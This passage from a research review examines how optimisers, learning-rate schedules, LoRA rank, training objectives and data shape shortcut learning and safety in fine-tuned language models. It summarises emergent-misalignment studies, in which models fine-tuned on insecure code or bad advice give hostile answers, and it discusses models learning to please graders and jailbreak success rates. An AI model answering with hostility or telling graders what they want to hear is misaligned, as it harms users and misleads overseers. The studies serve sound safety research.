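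The MultiNLI and CelebA results are stronger evidence against SGD than the earlier ones from *The Rich and the Simple*. The researchers tuned every optimiser extensively, and average accuracy was similar across them, so SGD's weaker performance on the worst group did not reflect a generally worse model. However, they chose large batches for all their experiments because earlier work had found that SGD falls further behind adaptive optimisers as batch size grows.

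They also compared Muon with reweighting, a direct remedy that gives rare examples more weight in the loss. Reweighting produced more balanced learning than Muon did, but Muon can be used without knowing which examples belong to which group.

Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, tested larger models on damaged inputs. They trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on ImageNet, then tested them on photographs with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog. They also trained language models of 124 million and 354 million parameters and tested them on text with typing errors. Muon had the best average result for all four models, though SGD did slightly better on blur and digital corruptions for the convolutional network.

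Muon's models also adapted well to new tasks. When Ruan and colleagues trained only a new final layer on the image models, Muon matched or beat the other optimisers on four new image datasets with both architectures. They fine-tuned all the language models with Adam to isolate the effect of the optimiser used in the original training. After fine-tuning on three sets of instructions, the models originally trained with Muon made better predictions than those originally trained with Adam.

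They tuned each optimiser separately but gave all of them the same training budget. Muon usually trains faster, so some of its lead may reflect a better fit to the training data. Their theorem removes this problem by comparing optimisers at equal training loss. In the theorem's data, classes belong to families, as dog breeds do, and each input has one feature for its family and another for its class. When the two features are equally strong and each family has ten classes, Muon's model separates families 3.3 times as strongly as it separates classes within a family, compared with 11 times for Adam without momentum. Muon's model therefore tells similar classes apart by a wider margin at the same loss. The theorem gives Muon a similar advantage over GD, except when the loss is extremely small.

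Planted shortcuts test which feature a model relies on when two features conflict. Corrupted photographs don't test this, because noise makes every feature harder to read without putting any of them in conflict. A model could therefore classify noisy photographs accurately and still rely on the wrong feature in a shortcut experiment.

### Why the results differ

Differences in the relative strength of the features explain much of the disagreement. In the coloured digits, the shortcut dominated the images, so an optimiser that learned the strongest component first was at a disadvantage. When the shortcut was a faint pixel, the digit was the stronger feature, so learning the strongest component first helped. Changing only the brightness of the pixel reversed the ranking of SGD and Muon. Braun and colleagues' theorem on memorised features contains a similar reversal.

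A feature's strength is hard to judge in advance, though. For images we can measure how much of the variation comes from colour, but the Boolean shortcut varied no more than any of the core bits. It was easier to learn because it was a single bit, whereas the correct rule combined eight. "Simple" can therefore mean strong in one experiment and easy to compute in another, and a feature can have either property without the other.

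The measured effect of optimiser choice also depends on when training stops. Muon's lead on rare groups was often largest early in training, and in the linear model it disappears at convergence. In the digit-and-pixel test, both networks lost accuracy on plain digits after their peak because they came to rely more on the pixel. On the Boolean task, longer training raised Adam's accuracy from 97.9% to 99.2% and left SGD's unchanged.

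Tuning adds a further difficulty because it often relies on knowing the shortcut. On MultiNLI and CelebA, both research teams chose settings by accuracy on the worst group of a validation set. This is a fair way to find the best each optimiser can do, but it requires labels for the shortcut. A developer who hasn't noticed the shortcut would choose settings by average accuracy, and could get a different ranking of the optimisers.

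### From shortcuts to safety failures

A model that relies on a planted shortcut is like one that learns to please its grader instead of doing its task. Suppose a developer trains a language model on scores from human graders. On most training questions, the graders prefer the correct answer, so "answer correctly" and "say what the grader wants to hear" both fit the scores. The two rules give different answers when a user holds a false belief and wants it confirmed. The optimiser may affect which rule the model relies on.

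The comparison is limited because the core feature in the benchmarks predicts the label at least as well as the shortcut does, whereas graders sometimes reward pleasing but wrong answers. On those examples, pleasing the grader fits the training data better than answering correctly, so any optimiser that fits them moves the model towards the wrong rule. The skin-lesion classifier that relied on doctors' ink marks had a similar flaw in its data.

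We also don't know which of the two rules would be simpler or stronger for a given optimiser. A coloured patch is easier to detect than the shape of a digit. But pleasing a grader may require a model of what the grader knows and believes, which could be harder to learn than the task itself, or it may need only a habit of agreeing. The experiments suggest that SGD would favour the wrong rule in some of these cases and Muon or Adam would in others, so they give no general reason to prefer one optimiser for safety.

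Changing the data can also have a much larger effect than changing the optimiser. On Dominoes, replacing SGD with Adam raised worst-group accuracy from 0.8% to 14.2%, while retraining the last layer of the SGD-trained network on balanced examples raised it to 71.0%. This retraining requires examples in which the shortcut and the core feature predict different labels. If the shortcut is pleasing the grader, these are cases where the grader is wrong, and someone has to be able to recognise them.

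## Fine-tuning studies of language models

Fine-tuning adapts a trained language model to a new task by continuing to train it on a smaller set of examples. It can also change how safely the model behaves on requests unlike those examples. Training on a narrow harmful task can make a model harmful more broadly, and training on harmless data can weaken its refusals. Researchers have tested how far these changes depend on the learning rate, its schedule, the number of trainable parameters and the training objective. Many of these choices also affect how much the model learns, so a model that comes out safer may be safer only because it learned less from the new data.

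### How researchers score emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave hostile answers to questions unrelated to code, and some of these answers expressed a wish to harm people. The researchers called this broad change emergent misalignment. Later studies produced it by fine-tuning models on bad medical, legal, financial and security advice.

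In the usual test, the fine-tuned model answers open-ended questions, and a second language model, the judge, rates each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) uses the original rule, under which an answer counts as misaligned if its alignment score is below 30 and its coherence score is above 50.

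This procedure can overcount. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out that the original study's rate of 20% came from eight questions the researchers had selected because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%.

The wording of the judge's instructions also affects the scores. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) asked judges to rate answers separately for alignment and harmlessness. For harmlessness, they told judges that a useless or garbled answer is not harmful in itself. On 200 ordinary user questions, the fine-tuned models averaged 34 for alignment but 68 for harmlessness. Many of the answers that scored badly for alignment were therefore probably poor rather than malicious.

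Some of the measured rate of misaligned answers comes from fine-tuning in general. When Kaczér and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on insecure code, it gave misaligned answers to 4.0% of general questions. The rate was 1.3% when they fine-tuned the same model on secure code, and 0.1% before any fine-tuning. Schreiber and Goldstein therefore count only the difference in rate between models trained on insecure and secure code.

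The coherence threshold can also exclude harmful answers from the misalignment count. After training on bad security advice, 19% of the smaller model's answers to general questions fell below the threshold, so they could not count as misaligned even if they were harmful.

### A narrow solution and a broad one

A model trained on bad medical advice could learn to give bad advice only about medicine, or it could learn to be harmful in general. Both rules fit the training examples. With ordinary fine-tuning, the model often learns the general rule, even though no term in the loss rewards harm on other subjects. This result, called emergent misalignment, therefore looks like a case of implicit bias. If the general rule is also the simpler one, the result would resemble the simplicity bias seen with planted shortcuts.

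Kaczér and colleagues showed that a model can learn something close to the narrow rule. They fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, on four harmful datasets. In one variant, they interleaved the harmful examples with ordinary instructions and harmless answers, adding 5% more data. In another, they added a KL penalty, which grows as the model's predicted probabilities move away from those of the original model:

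loss = usual training loss + 0.1 × KL divergence from the original model.

The table gives the share of misaligned answers from the smaller model. The narrow questions come from the same domain as the training data, so a high share on them means the model learned its harmful task.

| Training data | General questions: no defence | General: KL penalty | General: interleaving | Narrow questions: no defence | Narrow: KL penalty | Narrow: interleaving |
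|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0% | 0.4% | 0.6% | 51.6% | 25.7% | 51.7% |
| Legal | 25.3% | 2.2% | 2.3% | 22.7% | 8.7% | 21.2% |
| Medical | 19.8% | 1.6% | 4.4% | 51.7% | 35.8% | 52.0% |
| Security | 26.3% | 2.0% | 1.4% | 16.8% | 6.6% | 17.2% |

Interleaving reduced misalignment on general questions by 87% on average and barely changed it on narrow ones. The model can therefore learn the harmful task about as well without becoming broadly harmful. But interleaving works by changing the data so that a broadly harmful model no longer fits all the examples. The result does not show that a different optimiser would find the narrow solution from the harmful examples alone.

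The KL penalty reduced broad misalignment slightly more, by 91.5%, but the model also learned only about half as much of the harmful task, so part of the benefit comes from less learning. The penalty can also block harmless learning. Kaczér and colleagues trained the model on arithmetic in which the symbols had swapped meanings, so that "+" might mean "multiply". Ordinary fine-tuning brought accuracy to between 30% and 38%, depending on the swap, but accuracy stayed at 0% or 1% with the penalty. The penalty did no harm on questions in Faroese, which the model also had to learn.

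A KL penalty is an explicit term in the loss, so its effect is not implicit bias. The 2026 conference version of the study favours interleaving and finds that the choice of added examples matters, with the best overall results coming from texts that an aligned and a misaligned model predict with very different success.

### Learning-rate schedules at equal training loss

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues tested whether a different training path could lead to a less harmful model that fits the data equally well. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice using 29 learning-rate schedules (the number given in the paper's conference abstract). Some schedules lowered the rate along a cosine curve, with or without restarts, after a warm-up of 5, 30 or 80 steps out of roughly 300. Others raised and lowered it in repeated cycles.

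They then looked for pairs of runs in which one run had both a lower training loss and a better safety score than the other. The table gives the largest difference in safety score (out of 100) among these pairs.

| Test questions | Number | Largest gap in alignment | Largest gap in harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original emergent-misalignment set | 24 | 16.1 | 17.0 |
| Harmfulness benchmark, subset | 24 | 14.4 | 15.7 |
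| Harmfulness benchmark, full | 320 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| General user questions, subset | 24 | 9.9 | 18.8 |
| General user questions, larger subset | 200 | 4.1 | 4.1 |

The gaps between schedules shrank to a few points when the number of questions grew from 24 to 320. They would have stayed large if one schedule had led to a clearly safer solution. The larger number of questions should reduce random variation by a factor of about 3.7, and the gaps fell by factors of 7 and 10. Some gap would appear by chance anyway, because the table reports only the largest difference among the 406 possible pairs of the 29 schedules.

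Training loss predicted behaviour better. On the full harmfulness benchmark, its correlation with the alignment score was 0.84, so runs that fitted the risky advice more closely tended to behave worse. Across other models and datasets, harmlessness usually fell roughly in line with the logarithm of the loss. A study that compares training methods without matching the loss could mistake this relationship for an effect of the method.

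The experiment varied the schedule, not the optimiser, so it does not test a switch from Adam to SGD or Muon. The differences between schedules were also fairly mild. Schedules with the same learning rate produced similar loss curves, and the published curves use rates of 0.00001 and 0.00003, less than a third of the 0.0001 in Kaczér and colleagues' experiments. In linear regression, the schedule changes the direction from which SGD approaches the solution only if the early steps exceed a threshold set by the curvature. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues leave measuring sharpness to future work, so we cannot tell whether any schedule crossed a similar threshold.

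Cortesi and colleagues compared their small Transformer's forecasts input by input, which could reveal differences that average scores hide. The forecasts differed no more between Adam and Muon than between different starting weights.

### The number of trainable parameters

Most of these studies use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to each chosen weight matrix. The correction is the product of two thin matrices, and its rank is their shared inner dimension. For a matrix with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, a correction of rank 32 has 320,000 trainable numbers instead of 25 million.

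The AI safety organisation FAR.AI varied this rank in *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* (2025). Its researchers suspected that a low-rank correction lacks the capacity to learn the details of insecure coding, so training instead amplifies a harmful persona that the model already contains. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model at 18 ranks from 2 to 512, with three random seeds each. The loss on unseen examples of insecure code fell steadily as the rank rose. Misalignment increased up to a rank of about 50 and then declined.

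Above rank 50, models fitted the harmful task better and gave fewer misaligned answers. Less learning cannot explain this, and the experiment with schedules found no result of this kind. But the evidence is weak, because the misalignment rate was only around 2% and two questions accounted for most of it.

The scoring rule alone could have produced the decline. Models with lower loss more often answered ordinary questions with snippets of code, which judges tend to rate as incoherent. The rule excludes incoherent answers, so these models may have appeared safer because fewer of their answers counted. The researchers also stored the weights at lower precision for ranks above 192 to save memory, which is another difference between low and high ranks.

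Even if the pattern is real, it does not show an effect of the optimiser, because changing the rank changes which models fine-tuning can reach, much as changing the architecture would. The FAR.AI researchers speculate that SGD's bias towards simple solutions could strengthen the tendency to change persona, but their experiment did not vary the optimiser.

### Early stopping and lower learning rates

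Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models, with 4 to 671 billion parameters, on secure and insecure code. They tested the models on 240 unfinished sentences instead of the original questions, and a judge rated each completion from 0 to 10. Only two of the open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, were significantly more misaligned after training on insecure code than on secure code with both random seeds. Three others showed the effect with one seed.

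The results for the two seeds suggest roughly how large an optimiser effect would need to be. Each number in the table is the average score after secure training minus the average after insecure training.

| Model | Gap with one seed | Gap with the other |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99, not significant | 2.06 |

For two of these models, changing the seed alone moved the gap by more than a point.

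To test early stopping, Schreiber and Goldstein looked for the last checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) at which misalignment was not yet significant. They found one for each of the seven combinations of model and seed that became misaligned. On average, the model at that checkpoint had gained 93% of its final skill at writing insecure code. DeepSeek-V3.1 reached 93% with one seed and 100% with the other after 8 of the 40 steps. The lowest figure was 75%, for Qwen3-235B with one seed.

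These results show that a model's score on its new task can stop rising well before its behaviour elsewhere stops changing. Similarly, Braun and colleagues' linear classifier fitted every training label after one step, then became worse on new inputs as training continued. Training loss can keep falling after the task score reaches its maximum, and Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found more misalignment in runs with lower loss. Early stopping may therefore work because the model has fitted the harmful data less closely, even when its task score is the same. A checkpoint without significant misalignment may still be harmful, because a small effect can go undetected.

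Customers who fine-tune GPT-4o through OpenAI cannot choose among intermediate checkpoints in this way, so Schreiber and Goldstein lowered the learning rate to 3% of the default instead. The model kept 97.7% of its task performance, and the gap between secure and insecure training fell from 2.38 points to 0.56. They tried only one lower rate and did not compare the runs at equal loss, so slower learning could account for much of the improvement.

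Early stopping worked poorly when the training task was close to the behaviour under test. After fine-tuning on reckless medical advice, all 12 models became more misaligned. On average, the change appeared when the models had made 39% of their progress on the task, and no checkpoint had both 90% of the skill and unchanged alignment. Truthfulness was easier to protect. It declined in seven of the 12 models, and in four of the six cases that Schreiber and Goldstein analysed, early stopping prevented the decline while preserving at least 90% of the skill.

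Misalignment from insecure code is reportedly stronger in larger models, with consistent effects only above 200 billion parameters. Other harmful data can also misalign smaller models. Kaczér and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers to between 20% and 26% of general questions after training on bad medical, legal or security advice.

### Different objectives on the same task

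An objective is the formula that training minimises, so changing it is an explicit intervention. Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Matters*, compared six objectives with the same LoRA settings and learning rate. They trained models on harmless tasks such as school mathematics, then tested them with five kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that draw out a harmful answer.

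Models trained with the different objectives had similar attack success rates after 25,000 to 50,000 tokens of training, but the rates diverged from about 200,000 tokens. Models trained with ordinary supervised fine-tuning became more vulnerable to one well-known jailbreak, while those trained with ORPO, which also teaches the model to prefer safe responses over unsafe ones, remained the most resistant.

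The comparison matched the number of training tokens, not the loss. After 800,000 tokens of mathematics, ORPO's attack success rate was 8.7%, but the model solved only 60.0% of the test problems. With inoculation prompting, which asks for bad behaviour in some training prompts so that the model does not learn to show it unasked, the rate was 9.3% and the model solved 73.5%. ORPO's small safety advantage thus came with much less learning. ORPO also used pairs of safe and unsafe responses, which contain information about safety that ordinary supervised fine-tuning data lacks.

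Averages over all the jailbreaks and training lengths give a less clear ranking. On mathematics, the attack success rate was 6.8% for ORPO, 8.5% for ordinary fine-tuning, 10.1% for inoculation prompting and 11.5% with a KL penalty. On the other three datasets, the rates for all six objectives fell between 10.8% and 12.4%, with margins of error of nearly two points. Any benefit therefore depends on the task, the attack and the length of training.

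A separate test measured models' agreement with statements typical of manipulative, narcissistic or psychopathic people. Agreement rose after long training with either ordinary fine-tuning or inoculation prompting, but did not rise measurably with ORPO or the KL penalty. The same change in training can therefore affect jailbreak resistance and persona stability differently.

### Refusals after harmless fine-tuning

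Fine-tuning on harmless data can also make models refuse fewer harmful requests. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) noted that researchers had generally not explored how the learning rate or the optimiser changes this effect. They usually tested one configuration with a single run, and their results conflicted even on whether training for more epochs makes the effect worse.

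Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* that poor training settings cause much of the damage that fine-tuning does to safety. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly, a set of ordinary instructions and answers. By adjusting the learning rate, the batch size and the number of batches combined in each update, they reduced the share of harmful requests that the model answered from 15.96% to 4.62%. In a separate test, lowering only the learning rate reduced it from 15.56% to 8.56%.

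They trained for longer at the gentler settings to compensate for slower learning, and the models' scores on MT-Bench, a test of general instruction-following, stayed about the same. This is better than comparing runs after a fixed number of steps, but it does not ensure that the runs reached the same loss on Dolly. Llama-2-7B-Chat could already follow instructions, so it could still score well on MT-Bench after a run that had changed it very little.

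The data mattered at least as much as the settings. When Kim and colleagues replaced Dolly with a similar number of examples from ORCA, another harmless instruction dataset, the model answered none of the harmful requests, and its MT-Bench score rose from 3.88 to 4.83.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataRx*, found a similar effect of the learning rate on more specialised tasks. They fine-tuned three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on seven tasks, including mathematics, medical questions, translation and programming. For most of the tasks, raising the learning rate from 0.00002 to 0.0002 made all three models answer more harmful requests after training. The higher rate usually also improved accuracy on the task, so a developer who chose the learning rate by accuracy would tend to choose the less safe model. The comparison cannot separate the effect of larger steps from that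 of more learning.

Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, argue that researchers should set a target for task performance before comparing safety. They fine-tuned four models on tasks with checkable answers and measured accuracy and safety after each of five epochs. Accuracy generally kept rising. Harmful answers became more common in the first two epochs but then declined, and both 8-billion-parameter models ended about as safe as they began. More training on harmless data therefore does not always make a model less safe, and a study that stopped after one epoch could reach a different conclusion from one that continued.

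The study also found a serious problem with automated judges, which can misclassify a loss of ability as a loss of safety. Models trained on multiple-choice or yes/no questions sometimes answered harmful requests with a single letter or word. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, labelled many of these meaningless answers unsafe.

*DataRx* uses the same classifier, and three of its seven tasks are multiple-choice. Some of the damage it reports could come from this error, although the models also became less safe after tasks that require full written answers. Kim and colleagues' main measure has a related weakness. It counts an answer as safe only if it contains a phrase typical of refusals, so a garbled reply without one counts as unsafe.

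### Why unrelated behaviour changes

Fine-tuning a linear model with GD changes the output on a new input only to the extent that the input overlaps with the training inputs. In the two-parameter example, the input (2, −1) is perpendicular to the training input, so GD leaves the output at 0, while Adam raises it to 1/3.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues measured this kind of overlap in language models. They recorded the model's internal activations for each prompt before and after fine-tuning on harmful data. For each test prompt, they calculated how much of its original activation lay within the 128 main directions of the training prompts' activations. During fine-tuning, the activations of test prompts with more overlap shifted more like those of the training prompts.

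In layer 32, at the last token of each prompt, a curve based on overlap explained 84% of the variation in this resemblance, averaged over three combinations of model and data. Overlap with random directions explained only 3%. In layer 64, the last layer, real overlap explained only 26%.

This supports the idea that the effects of fine-tuning spread to requests that the model represents similarly, even if they seem unrelated to a human reader. However, it concerns changes in activations, and similar changes do not guarantee similarly harmful answers. It also does not test the difference between GD and Adam in the linear example. That difference would matter most for requests with little overlap, because GD would leave them almost unchanged and Adam might not.

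### Remedies from continual learning

Rehearsal, a standard method in continual learning, mixes examples of the old behaviour into the new data so that a model can learn new tasks without losing old ones. *DataRx* tests rehearsal by adding one safety example, drawn from either of two public collections, for every 100 task examples. Its own method selects safety examples for which the model's internal refusal signal is much weaker for its current answer than for the safe reference answer. The table gives the share of harmful requests that each model answered after fine-tuning, averaged over the seven tasks.

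| Added safety examples | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 19.1% | 78.8% |
| BeaverTails, random | 59.2% | 50.1% | 88.3% |
| BeaverTails, selected | 13.7% | 12.3% | 62.4% |
| Aegis, random | 7.5% | 13.8% | 37.8% |
| Aegis, selected | 4.3% | 4.6% | 30.0% |

Adding random examples from BeaverTails made all three models less safe, which Zhang, Zhou and colleagues attribute to low-quality examples in the collection. Adding the selected examples improved safety in every case. Changing 1% of the data, with the learning rate held at 0.0002, had a large effect on safety. Task accuracy generally changed by no more than about two percentage points, so the safety differences probably do not come from how well the models learned their tasks.

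Another approach keeps the model close to its original weights. Kim and colleagues maintain a running average of the weights during fine-tuning,

average ← η × average + (1 − η) × current weights,

where η is a number just below 1 (not the step size here). The average starts at the original model. If η were 0.99, the original weights would still contribute about 37% of it after 100 steps. Using this average as the final model reduced the share of harmful requests answered to about 3%, without any safety data and with similar scores on general tests. Because the average lags behind the trained weights, it may also have learned less from the new data.

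*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) suggests why staying close could help. It finds that harmless fine-tuning gradually moves the weights towards directions associated with danger­ous behaviour, while barely changing their position along directions associated with safety. Many small movements can therefore add up to a loss of refusals, even when no single example does much damage. The paper predicts which training data are risky from each example's contribution to this drift.

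Kim and colleagues' runs with a low learning rate were safer even though they trained for more epochs. This suggests that the direction or smoothness of the path may matter, as well as the total distance the weights move. But the low-rate runs may still have covered less distance, in which case distance alone could explain the result.

*AsFT* (2025) limits the direction of the updates instead. It takes the difference between the weights of an aligned model and its unaligned version as a safe direction, and penalises updates perpendicular to it. In the paper's comparison, two defences that rely on safety data worked well only within a narrow range of learning rates, and harmful answers increased rapidly outside it. *AsFT* kept harmful answers low over a wider range.
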